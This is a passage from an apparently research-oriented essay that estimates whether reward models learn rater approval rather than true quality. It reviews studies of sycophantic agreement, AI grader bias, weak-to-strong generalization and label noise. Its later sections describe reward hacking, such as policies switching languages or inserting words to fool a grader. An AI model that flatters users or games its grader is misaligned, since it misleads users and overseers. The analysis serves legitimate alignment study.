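| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 10.9% | 8.8% | 2.0 points |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 6.6% | 6.5% | 0.1 points |

The first two gaps are too large to be sampling error, while the third is indistinguishable from zero. So raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena do favour wrongful agreement, but only slightly. Where just one response in HH-RLHF wrongly agreed, it won about 58% of the time. (The gaps differ slightly from the subtractions because of rounding.)

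Many of the comparisons in the middle columns may be mistakes by the grader. The grader agreed with human experts on 93% of held-out examples. Random errors on 7% of responses would alone make the two responses in a pair appear to differ about 13% of the time, nearly as often as they did in HH-RLHF. The held-out examples were probably harder than most, so the real error rate may be lower. The gaps between the columns are more reliable than the columns themselves, because mistakes unrelated to which response won should add equally to both columns.

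Raters also penalized responses for the opposite fault of wrongly contradicting the user. In HH-RLHF, only the rejected response did this in 8.5% of comparisons, and only the preferred response did in 5.9%. A simple preference for agreement would explain both results, and it would lead to the right choice half of the time.

Raters' preference for agreeable responses varies widely, though. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable response had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. When the user made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction, Arena voters slightly favoured the less agreeable response, while HH-RLHF raters still favoured the more agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that how each project collected its data matters, since a site visitor voting for a favourite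 is doing a different task from an annotator asked to consider values.

### Mistakes the learner can recognise

A rater's error is evidence that the target is approval rather than goodness only if the learner can identify the better response. A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues shows how much this matters. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they paired a truthful correction with a persuasive response that agreed with the misconception. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. For the hardest group, the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 chose the false response 45% of the time.

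Sharma and colleagues ranked a misconception as harder when Claude 2 gave it a higher probability of being true. For a learner that gave the same probabilities, many of the raters' mistakes would not count as disagreement cases, but a current model would detect more of the mistakes.

Confident wording causes rater errors that a capable learner should be able to recognise. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, hidden instructions made models write in either an assertive or a hesitant style. Crowdworkers then looked for errors in 1,500 outputs, and the paper's authors carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error. The authors found fewer factual errors in the hesitant responses than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers found more. Raters comparing an ordinary response with a hesitant one could therefore easily prefer the less accurate one.

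When a separate group of crowdworkers scored responses from 1 to 5, factual errors also had little effect on the overall score, while refusals lowered it most. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall score, although better answers may simply sound more assertive. The more recent tests by Fein and colleagues found that current reward models also favor confident responses. We need to know how often the less accurate response wins in a preference dataset because it sounds more confident, but none of these studies measures this.

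### Harm ratings and the state of the rater

Ghafouri and colleagues report a much larger figure for unreliable labels. Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This figure can't be used in the break-even formula, because the raters judged single prompts instead of choosing the better of two responses.

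Raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the rest, so the inconsistency was not just noise around a shared view. But the data don't establish that the consistent raters were right. They may have been stricter, or they may have looked consistent because they scored nearly everything close to 100, which leaves little room to vary. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, and the study leaves open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

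There are no figures for how often the rater's condition causes errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose tests but report no measurements of their own. They note that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from moderating harmful content, with less from ranking chatbot responses. Existing preference datasets rarely record enough about the raters to check for the effect directly.

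### Labels from AI graders

AI graders have made very large preference datasets affordable. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels used to train the latest models is unknown.

Some of these graders' biases are stronger than people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited human judges to compare two versions of an answer, one of which flattered the user, and the judges chose the flattering version about half of the time. Three proprietary models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic chose it about 75–85% of the time. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may favor flattery less.

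Different AI graders also tend to make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score that compares how often two models give the same answer with how often they would do so by chance, given their accuracies:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated, and the formula corrects for this. A score of zero means that they agree no more than independent models would, and a positive score means that their mistakes overlap. Among 130 open models available by early 2025, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even though Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers.

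They also tested whether models give higher grades to models similar to themselves. Nine models judged the written answers of 39 others to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a large Llama model's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right while the small Qwen model got 41%.

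Systematic errors by AI graders give stronger evidence for the approval target than those by human raters. An AI grader can give the same verdict every time it sees a comparison, so its labels may contain little random error. If the random error rate falls from 25% to 5%, each case where approval and goodness disagree provides 3.8 bits of evidence for the approval target instead of 0.79.

But the overlap also hides some errors from the learner, because the learner is a language model too and may share the grader's mistaken beliefs. The learner can recognise errors of taste and favouritism more easily than errors of knowledge, and it will recognise more of both if it is much more capable than its grader.

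Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones. Across 15 classification tasks, the smaller models had an average accuracy of 79.2%, and training raised the larger models' average from 75.1% to 82.5%. The larger models ended up more accurate than their supervisors, so they had not simply learned to reproduce their supervisors' mistakes. They improved most when the two models' mistakes were least alike.

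A learner from the same family as its grader might also be able to describe the approval target very easily, because it may need only its own first impression to predict the grader's verdict. The prior gap could then be close to zero, and a few recognisable errors would be enough to favour approval.

### The sum for four datasets

Wrongful agreement is the best place to start the count because it is the only kind of rater error whose frequency has been measured in several large preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, about 36% of the sampled examples contained a claim that the grader could assess, assuming that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the full 50,000. That is about 61,000 comparisons in the whole dataset. Given the gap of 2.3 points, raters chose the wrongly agreeing response in about 1,400 more of these comparisons than they rejected it.

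If the random error rate is 25%, raters choose the wrong response in three out of four disagreement cases, so every four cases produce two more wrong labels than right ones. A surplus of 1,400 wrong labels then implies about 2,800 disagreement cases, or 1.7% of the dataset. At 0.79 bits each, these cases favor the approval target by about 2,200 bits.

This assumes that the response that wrongly agreed was the worse one, but it may have been clearer or more useful in other ways. Suppose instead that well-informed raters would have split evenly whenever only one of the two responses wrongly agreed. The approval target then gains only by predicting that the wrongly agreeing response wins 58% of the time, a gain of about 170 bits in HH-RLHF. The table gives both estimates.

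| Dataset | Comparisons | Implied disagreement cases | Main estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 170,000 | 2,800 | 2,200 bits | 170 bits |
| Chatbot Arena release | 140,000 | 1,400 | 1,100 bits | 60 bits |
| Community Alignment | 600,000 pairs | 260 | 200 bits | 1 bit |
| Llama 2 data, if it resembles HH-RLHF | 1.4 million | 23,000 | 18,000 bits | 1,400 bits |

The gaps and the share of examples with claims were measured, but they depend on an AI grader's verdicts. The dataset sizes are known. The random error rate is a guess that the agreement figures partly support. The quality of the responses, apart from their agreement with the user, is also a guess. The Chatbot Arena calculation also assumes that the public release resembles the sample and contains no ties. The Llama 2 entry is speculative, because Meta has not published the data and its contractors may have been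 more careful than Anthropic's crowdworkers. The Community Alignment figure uses three pairs from each choice between four responses. Its gap could easily be zero, in which case its total would be zero too.

If the approval target takes 25 more bits to describe than the goodness target, wrongful agreement alone is enough to favour approval in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, even on the low estimate. In Community Alignment, the result depends on which estimate is right.

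The estimates are too uncertain to show whether the errors in either dataset exceed a gap of 1,000 bits. The main estimate is well above 1,000 bits for HH-RLHF and barely above it for Chatbot Arena, but the low estimates for both are far below it. Other errors would add to these totals. For example, if confident wording led raters to choose a less accurate response in another 1% of HH-RLHF, and the learner could recognise these mistakes, they would add about 1,300 bits. The 1% is a made-up figure, since nobody has measured the real one.

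None of the four comes close to 100,000 bits. HH-RLHF could not reach that however many systematic errors its raters made, because with 25% random errors its labels can hold at most about 32,000 bits of evidence. The Llama 2 data would need disagreement cases in about 10% of comparisons to reach it. A dataset as large as SynPref-40M would need them in only 0.3%, or in less than 0.1% if its labels had a random error rate of 5%. Such rates seem plausible for AI graders, but the true rate in SynPref-40M is unknown.

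### How many kinds of error there are

The totals above compare approval with the plain goodness target. The listed-bias target is harder for approval to beat, because it can cover a frequent mistake with a single rule. If one 25-bit rule described all the wrongful agreement in HH-RLHF, those 2,800 cases would add only 25 bits to the case for a rater model. Wrongful agreement differs between moral and factual claims, and between users who welcome correction and users who don't, which suggests that several rules would be needed, but perhaps five or ten rather than hundreds.

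Studies mostly suggest that raters' choices can be predicted from a short list of features. *What's In My Human Feedback?* covered seven datasets, and in each a small number of understandable features accounted for most of what a black-box model could predict about the labels. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues used 23 features to predict 71.3% of held-out choices in HH-RLHF, while a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data predicted about 72%.

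Several of the 23 features, such as truthfulness, are good reasons to prefer a response. Even if all 23 were rater errors, each common enough to justify its own 25-bit rule, they would contribute only 575 bits towards a gap of 1,000.

But these methods are better at finding common patterns than rare ones. A feature that affects one comparison in ten thousand hardly changes prediction accuracy, and a language model asked to look for 23 features will not report a 24th. Mistakes like the one about Luganville may be spread over thousands of subjects, with only a few examples of each. No short list would cover them, but a model of what raters don't know might predict them all. To make up the remaining 425 bits, HH-RLHF would need about 540 such mistakes, or roughly one in 300 comparisons. Checking a few thousand of its labels against expert answers would show whether it has them.

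## Experiments that change the kind of error and keep the error rate fixed

Finding the systematic errors in a real dataset takes experts who know the right answers. Researchers can do without the experts if they start with correct labels and add the errors themselves. They then know which labels are wrong, and they can change how predictable the errors are while keeping the number of errors the same. If the break-even calculation is roughly right, a model should learn the correct answers despite a great many random errors, but should learn to reproduce errors that follow a short rule.

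### When the right label is still the most common one

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained image classifiers on correctly labelled images mixed with up to 100 randomly labelled images for each correct one. With handwritten digits, a network trained at the 100-to-one ratio still identified 91% of new digits. With small photographs in ten categories, the best network reached 85% accuracy at a ratio of ten to one.

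Networks can easily learn the right answer despite random labels because those labels spread evenly over all the wrong answers, so a second experiment concentrated them on one wrong answer. This time there were 20 noisy labels for each correct one. If the noise is even, images of a 3 carry the label "3" about 14% of the time and each other label about 9.5% of the time. Rolnick and colleagues made one wrong label more and more common until it was as frequent as the right one. Accuracy hardly changed until the two were almost equally common, and then it dropped. Wentworth, reading the paper's graph, estimated that it fell from nearly 90% to about 50%, which is roughly what a network would score by choosing between two equally common labels.

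The alignment researcher Alex Turner cited this study against Yudkowsky's claim about raters' errors. Turner argued that mislabelling a digit in the same way much of the time is a compactly describable error, so accuracy should worsen steadily as the error becomes more common, but it doesn't. Wentworth replied that the test scores only the network's most probable answer. If 20% of the images of a 1 are labelled "7", a network that has learned the labels perfectly gives "7" a probability of 20% and "1" a probability of 80% for each image of a 1. Its most probable answer is still "1", so the test counts it as correct even though the network has learned the error.

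Wentworth is right about the measure, because accuracy on these datasets can't distinguish a network that predicts the labels from one that predicts the truth. The right label was always at least as common as any wrong one, so there are no disagreement cases and the two networks give the same answers. The noise also depended only on which digit the image showed, so the network couldn't pick out particular images that were usually mislabelled. The study does count against a looser version of Yudkowsky's claim, that any consistent bias in the labels would spoil the result.

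One reply to Wentworth pointed out that accuracy on harder images falls as noise increases, even while the right label remains the most common. If only the most common label mattered, accuracy wouldn't fall. It probably falls because a network learns from small batches of examples, in which the noise doesn't fully cancel. When Rolnick and colleagues simulated infinitely large batches of digits, accuracy no longer fell with noise.

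Their results also test part of the break-even calculation. To reach 90% accuracy on digits, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Including the random labels, the totals are 22,000 and 510,000, so the second case took 23 times as many. In the calculation, the evidence in a very noisy label is proportional to the square of its advantage over chance. That advantage is one in 11 in the first case and one in 51 in the second, so the calculation predicts about 21 times as many labels. The agreement is close, but it tests only the point at which a learner first finds the truth in the noise, not the later point at which approval overtakes goodness.

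### Errors the student can and cannot reproduce

OpenAI researchers tested different kinds of error more directly in 2023, when GPT-4 was the company's strongest model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models in place of fallible human raters. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on its answers. The larger model, or *student*, could learn to give the right answer or to predict the answer of its supervisor, mistakes included. This is the choice between goodness and approval in miniature. To measure the outcome, they used the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

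share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model after training on correct labels. The score is 0 for a student that copies its supervisor perfectly and 1 for a student unaffected by the supervisor's mistakes.

On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10%. The reward-model task looks much more like RLHF, but its "correct" labels are the choices of human raters. It therefore measures whether a student copies a small model's departures from those choices, and can't show whether the student copies the raters' own mistakes.

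In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied the kind of error. The first experiment used linear probes on SciQ, a set of science questions. They took a language model's internal representation of each question, a long list of numbers, and trained the supervisor to judge answers from only the first part of the list. The student was given more of the list, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. After training on about 13,000 of the supervisor's labels, students were hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and they agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right.

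For comparison, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels. Both sets had the same number of errors, so the difference came from whether the student could predict the errors.

The supervisor's rule used fewer of the numbers than the correct rule, so its description was probably at least as short. If so, the prior gap was zero or negative, and the calculation predicts that the student will copy the supervisor after very few errors, or even none. The experiment confirms that prediction but doesn't show what happens when the prior favors goodness.

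Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general result of this kind for students that learn linearly. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. In the simplest case, only the first part is added to the squared error that the student would make with perfect labels. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other. A supervisor's average squared error therefore isn't enough to predict its student's error. The proof doesn't cover fine-tuning a whole neural network, which isn't linear.

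Burns and colleagues also tried labels with both kinds of error. They took a supervisor that the student could reproduce and flipped some of its labels at random. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so it had learned the predictable errors but not the random ones.

That result seems to conflict with the idea that noise can protect goodness, but the formula can account for it, since noise doesn't protect goodness when the prior gap is zero or negative. Burns and colleagues also added random noise to the labels in their main experiments, where copying was harder. The students reproduced the supervisor's labels less well, especially early in training, but they didn't end up more accurate. Noise also slows down learning the right answers, so it can delay copying without improving the final result. The researchers describe these trials as preliminary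 and didn't tune the amount of noise carefully.

### Six patterns and a label in the prompt

A second set of experiments in the appendix covered six kinds of error, all with the same error rate. One set of labels came from a real weak model. For the others, Burns and colleagues started from the correct labels and flipped the same number in different ways:

- on random questions
- on the longest prompts
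- on the shortest prompts
- on the questions where the large model, trained on correct labels, was least confident
- on the questions that it answered correctly with the most confidence

The share of the gap that students recovered varied widely across the six. Students trained on random errors often kept improving throughout training. Students trained on a weak model's errors often improved at first and then began to copy the errors. When the labels on the longest prompts were flipped, students began copying the errors much sooner.

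The calculation predicts that order. A rule for the longest prompts takes few bits to describe because it needs little more than a length cutoff. A small language model's mistakes have some pattern, but it is complicated. Random errors have no pattern, so no rule can cover them.

The comparison doesn't locate the break-even count, because it changes the length of the description and keeps the number of errors the same. The number of errors was also large. If a supervisor gets 30% of 10,000 questions wrong, a rule based on prompt length covers 3,000 errors, while a 25-bit rule would break even after a few dozen errors at most. The student also only has to learn "the right answer, reversed when the prompt is long". This is a listed-bias target with one entry, so the result doesn't show that the student learned a model of its supervisor.

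In the last experiment, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked the student for its own. On average, students then recovered essentially none of the gap (0.002 ± 0.003), compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. They had also developed a *confidence loss*, an extra training term that rewards a student for keeping its own confident predictions when they conflict with the label. This had raised the share recovered to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but with the verdict in the prompt the share was only 0.046 ± 0.108.

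Here the approval target is almost as short as a target can be, because the student only has to repeat a word from the prompt. The goodness target is longer by whatever subject knowledge the student needs to answer correctly. Preference datasets don't print the rater's choice in the prompt, but users often state their opinions there. Where raters reward agreement with the user, a student can predict some of the raters' mistakes from those opinions. The user's opinion is a far weaker clue than the label itself, so the effect should be far weaker.

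### How much of the student's error is copied

Wentworth and Turner disagreed about what the main weak-to-strong results imply. Wentworth estimated from the paper's graphs how many of a typical student's mistakes came from its supervisor, the weak model. The supervisor gets about 60% of the language questions right. The student disagrees with it on about 10% of those questions, which adds 6 percentage points of error, and agrees with it on about 70% of the questions it gets wrong, which adds 28 points. Wentworth therefore attributed 28 of the student's 34 points of error to learning the supervisor's errors. He concluded that this was already the main obstacle to better performance.

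The sum is correct, but another commenter objected that the last step works only if a student trained on correct labels would get all those questions right. Some questions are hard for every model, and models from the same family tend to fail on the same ones. A student and supervisor of the same size would make much the same mistakes even if both had learned only from correct labels, in which case the student would have copied none of them.

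Wentworth's figure of 28 points is better read as a rough upper limit on the errors caused by the supervisor's labels, because the large model might make some of the same errors even after training on correct labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would still get 15% of the questions wrong, and that 12 of those 15 points fall on questions the supervisor also gets wrong. Then the supervisor's labels account for about 16 of the 28 points. If the large model would get only 5% wrong, with 4 points shared, they account for about 24. The graphs Wentworth used don't show which case is closer to the truth, because they leave out how often a model trained on correct labels agrees with the supervisor's mistakes. Wentworth also chose 70% as a middle value from a wide range, so the limit is lower for the strongest students.

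The confidence loss provides better evidence. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, using the same student and the same labels. It also made students agree less with their supervisors' mistakes. About 55 of the 75 percentage points that ordinary training left unrecovered were therefore within the student's reach, so most of the shortfall can't have been due to a lack of knowledge. For this pair of models, Wentworth's conclusion looks right even though his method overcounts.

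Turner replied that copying decreases with scale. Larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn those errors. Turner concluded that biased labels do not obviously lead to disaster, but accepted that labelling mistakes will cause some real problems.

The trend is real, although the calculation gave one reason to expect the opposite, since a more capable student recognises more disagreement cases. The commenter's point may explain part of the trend, because a stronger student makes fewer mistakes of its own that happen to match the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues also suggest that large pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones when data is limited. A large model already has a good representation of the right answers but not of a small model's confusions, so the prior gap in the calculation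 may grow as the student gets larger.

That advantage may not carry over to human raters. The same researchers warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour well, including human mistakes, whereas the students in their experiments may have lacked features suited to imitating a weak model. The trend also didn't improve results on every task. In chess puzzles, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap from a given supervisor, and on the reward-model data the share almost never exceeded 20% at any size. Turner's evidence supports the claim that students don't automatically learn every predictable error, but it is weaker as a forecast for models trained on human ratings.

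### Changing the number of wrong labels

To find a break-even count, an experiment must vary the number of systematic errors while keeping their kind the same. Burns and colleagues nearly did this unintentionally. On the reward-model data, when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen the whole dataset once. Every label it saw was new, so a graph of its accuracy over training also shows accuracy against the number of labels.

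This rise and fall resembles the range of dataset sizes that are large enough for a model to learn goodness but too small for it to learn approval. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on the reward-model data and about 15 points more on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues could find that moment only by checking against correct labels. They expected that a student fitting unlimited weak labels would eventually copy them perfectly, which also follows from the calculation. The match is suggestive but not exact, because the student's weights also change during training in ways unrelated to how many errors it has seen.

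Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers from scratch on mathematical problems with both correct and incorrect solutions, and varied the proportion that were incorrect. In the main experiment, each problem appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. He measured how much probability the network gave the right answer compared with all the wrong answers his error generator could have produced. A network that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%.

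When the errors were random, the largest of these networks, with 86 million parameters, preferred the right answer in 59.0% of pairs. When the errors followed a single false rule, it preferred the right answer in 48.8%, which amounts to no preference after accounting for the wrong answers being slightly shorter. It preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when correct solutions made up 40% of the data and the false rule supplied the rest, and in 90% when correct solutions made up 20%.

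These networks began with no knowledge of mathematics, so the prior gap between the two rules was probably near zero. In that case, the calculation predicts that the networks will prefer the more common answer, and they did. But their preference shifted more gradually than the calculation implies. A learner that had fitted the proportions exactly would have preferred the false answer in nearly every pair at 60%. Varying the proportion also can't separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their share of the data. That would take an experiment that kept the number of errors fixed and added correct labels of other kinds.

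In another experiment that bears on the prior gap, Krestnikov made the false rule longer by having it add a number from a stored table to one step of the calculation. The tables had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. If networks penalise a false rule in proportion to its length, the right answer's share should rise as the table grows, but it didn't. In the 86-million-parameter network, that share was 55.6% with one entry and between 51% and 53% with more. Krestnikov therefore withdrew an earlier claim that networks prefer the truth more strongly when the false alternative takes longer to describe.

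The break-even formula doesn't predict a steady gain either. It predicts that a rule wins once enough errors have paid for its length, however long it is. If each entry in the largest table is one of 18 values, the table takes about 270 bits to write out, and each wrong answer that it predicts saves about 4 bits. Some 65 wrong answers should have been enough, and the data contained more than 1,300. Yet the networks failed to learn the longer tables fully. So for this kind of rule, real networks needed far more errors than the calculation says. (The one-entry rule is also a puzzle, because the network mildly favoured the right answer over it, unlike the other single false rules.)

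Krestnikov also trained larger networks, of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, on wrong answers chosen from the same set in different ways. When the choice was random, the right answer's share was about 55–57%. When a single visible digit in the problem determined the choice, the share fell to 43–45%. When the choice depended on the sum of all the numbers in the problem, the share stayed at 53–56%, because the networks never learned that rule. Errors that follow an exact rule behave like random ones if the learner can't learn the rule. A share below 50% may mean only that the network became less sure of the right answer, since the networks still gave the right answer more probability than the wrong answer the rule selected.

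Pretrained models start with some ability to find the right answers, so they are closer to the case of human feedback. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a 395-million-parameter language model to sort messages into categories, using 2,818 labelled examples. Randomly replacing 10% of the labels made no detectable difference to its accuracy of 86.9%. Replacing 20% reduced accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, and replacing 40% reduced it by 8.7. When they instead replaced 20% of the labels consistently, always with the category that the model most easily confused with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, nearly as much as with 40% random errors.

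In this experiment, the right label was still the most common for every category, as it was for Rolnick's digits, but consistent errors did real damage. Dataset size probably explains the difference. With only a few dozen examples of some answers, a model can learn a common error as the rule. The numbers are rough because each noisy condition had only one training run, and Khan and Misri used their test set to choose the confusable categories, which may exaggerate the damage. They didn't vary the number of consistent errors, so the result shows that the kind of error matters but doesn't give a threshold.

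In other experiments, too, models tolerated many errors when the errors were random. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a model still learned well from mathematical problems when 60% of the answers were wrong. With 90% wrong, it did worse than a model trained on a single problem with the right answer. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports that transformers learning addition coped with random labels on up to 80% of the data. Training them on their own earlier mistakes did more harm than training them on random labels of similar accuracy.

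### When more labels do not help

A larger dataset averages out random errors, but whether it helps with a supervisor's biases depends on how those biases relate to the data. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors that rely on misleading clues. Most photographs of cows show pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so a weak model may learn to recognise the background and mislabel a cow in a desert. Cows in deserts are a minority group, and the supervisor's errors on them are predictable.

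Liu and colleagues derived the student's expected error for a linear model. One part comes from noise in the supervisor's training data, another comes from the misleading clue, and a third shrinks as the student sees more of the supervisor's labels. If the minority group makes up the same share of the supervisor's training data and the student's, the student always does better than its supervisor given enough labels. If the shares differ, the error from the clue can stay too large for that, however many labels the student sees. The student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the shares. For example, if the minority makes up 40% of the supervisor's data and 10% of the student's, the student may never do better than its supervisor when the two groups look different enough.

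The same pattern appeared on four image datasets, in experiments that used pretrained vision models and trained only the final layer. When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data, giving the student a more balanced set of images reduced the student's advantage. Balanced data is the usual remedy for misleading clues, but the biased supervisor labelled these images, so more minority images probably meant more predictable errors.

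That would fit the break-even calculation, but the study varied the share of each group rather than the number of wrong labels, so it doesn't show how many errors made the difference. It partly helped to retrain the student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that penalises confident disagreement with a label less heavily. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Like the confidence loss in the OpenAI experiments, it works by letting the student give less weight to labels that conflict with what it has already learned.

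### A learner that produces its own errors

In the experiments described so far, the experimenters decided how many errors the learner saw. In reinforcement learning, the learner writes the responses, so it can end up writing more of the kind the grader gets wrong. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on long sums with a grader whose mistakes they controlled. With an accurate grader, the models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

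Random grading errors slowed this down but hardly changed the final result. The same was true when the grader consistently rejected some correct answers. In an extreme version, the grader rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to add repetitive words that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Consistently accepting wrong answers did much more harm. When the grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500, and the model stopped improving. When the grader accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly", the model opened with that word and mostly reasoned correctly, but its accuracy levelled off below its potential. When the required word was "python", the model wrote code-like text with an arbitrary number as the supposed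 output, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

The initial error rate didn't predict which of these would happen. Egashira and colleagues allowed errors on only one side of the right answer, which halved the range of wrong answers that the grader accepted. The grader then made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because the reward now pushed their answers in one direction. The initial frequency of an error did matter in another experiment, in which the grader rewarded particular three-token phrases. Among phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers, those that were common at first led to collapse, while rare ones died out.

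We therefore can't apply the reward model's break-even count directly to the policy. The reward model learns from a fixed dataset, whose errors we can count in advance, but an error that was rare in that dataset can become common during policy training if exploiting it increases reward. These experiments used sums and a rule-based grader rather than human preferences, but a policy trained with RLHF can exploit errors in the same way.

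They also show how little a model's outputs reveal about its aims. When Egashira and colleagues used an accurate grader on one step in every ten, models that had only levelled off mostly recovered. In most cases they kept the rewarded phrase or pattern and combined it with correct reasoning. A model that aims at right answers and has a habit of saying "Certainly" would behave this way, but so would one that aims at whatever the grader accepts and has learned that two graders now alternate.

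The weak-to-strong experiments leave the same question open. A student that repeats its supervisor's label may have learned what this supervisor tends to get wrong, or only a rule about long prompts. To tell which, researchers would have to give the student new information about its supervisor and see whether its answers changed, as Højmark and colleagues did with models trained on automated graders. The experiments with planted errors measured only whether the student's answers were right and how often they matched the labels.

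## Where neural network training departs from the Bayesian calculation

Developers train neural networks by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). The network predicts a small batch of labels, and an algorithm nudges each weight in the direction that would have improved those predictions. No step calculates description lengths or compares hypotheses, so the break-even count applies to a real reward model only if many small nudges have roughly the same result as weighing simplicity against fit.

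### Simple functions come up more often

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, looked for a preference for simplicity in networks that had not yet learned anything. They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The functions took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave a yes-or-no output, so there were 2¹²⁸ of them. If all had been equally likely, the same function would almost never have come up twice. Instead, simple functions came up again and again, and a function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity:

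P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

K(f) is the complexity of the function f, measured by how far a compression algorithm can shorten the list of f's outputs, and a and b are constants. The Bayesian calculation assumes that each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, which corresponds to a = 1. If a were 0.5, a prior gap of 1,000 bits would favor goodness by only 500 bits.

How well a network generalises depends on how strongly it prefers simple functions. When Mingard and colleagues drew the random weights from a much wider range, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the trained network generalised much worse, because the number of functions doubles with each additional bit of complexity and the preference was now too weak to offset that growth.

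They then trained networks on half of the 128 possible inputs, from 1,000 random starting points, and compared the results with a Bayesian prediction. The prediction multiplied the prior from the random weights by how well functions of each complexity fit the data, and it closely matched the complexity of the functions that training found. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) made a similar comparison for several standard networks and datasets and concluded that SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner to a first approximation, with smaller departures that depend on the training algorithm.

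These experiments test the prior better than the trade-off between fit and complexity. The networks trained until they fitted every label, so a function either matched the data or was ruled out. A reward model never fits its labels perfectly, and whether it learns goodness or approval depends on how training weighs a slightly better fit against extra complexity. The networks also started from random weights, whereas a reward model starts from a language model, in which pretraining has already made some concepts much easier to use than others. Mingard and colleagues expect such models to have biases well beyond simplicity.

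What counts as simple also depends on the network's design. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) reports that shallow transformers easily learn a prediction rule that requires only selecting and counting symbols, which a single attention head can do. If the network must first work out groups from the counts, shallow transformers fail to learn the rule and deeper ones succeed. This could help explain Krestnikov's result with the false rules that used a stored table. The tables could be written out in a few hundred bits, but a rule that uses such a table is still hard to learn if the network has no easy way to look things up in it.

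### A prior gap that grows with the dataset

*Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a way to measure complexity in terms of the network's own weights. Its central result concerns the *free energy* of a region of weight settings, which is the length of the message needed to encode the data using that region. A Bayesian learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. As *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) sets out, this is approximately

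F = nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss per example at the best setting in the region. The first term therefore measures fit. The second measures complexity, and λ is the *learning coefficient*, which describes how precisely the weights have to be set.

Some weight settings have a loss within a small tolerance of the best, and λ describes how fast their volume shrinks as the tolerance does. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify a good enough setting. With n examples, a learner can justify a tolerance of about 1/n, which takes log₂ n halvings, or λ log₂ n bits in total. λ is half the number of weights if every weight matters separately, and small if many weights can change without affecting the predictions.

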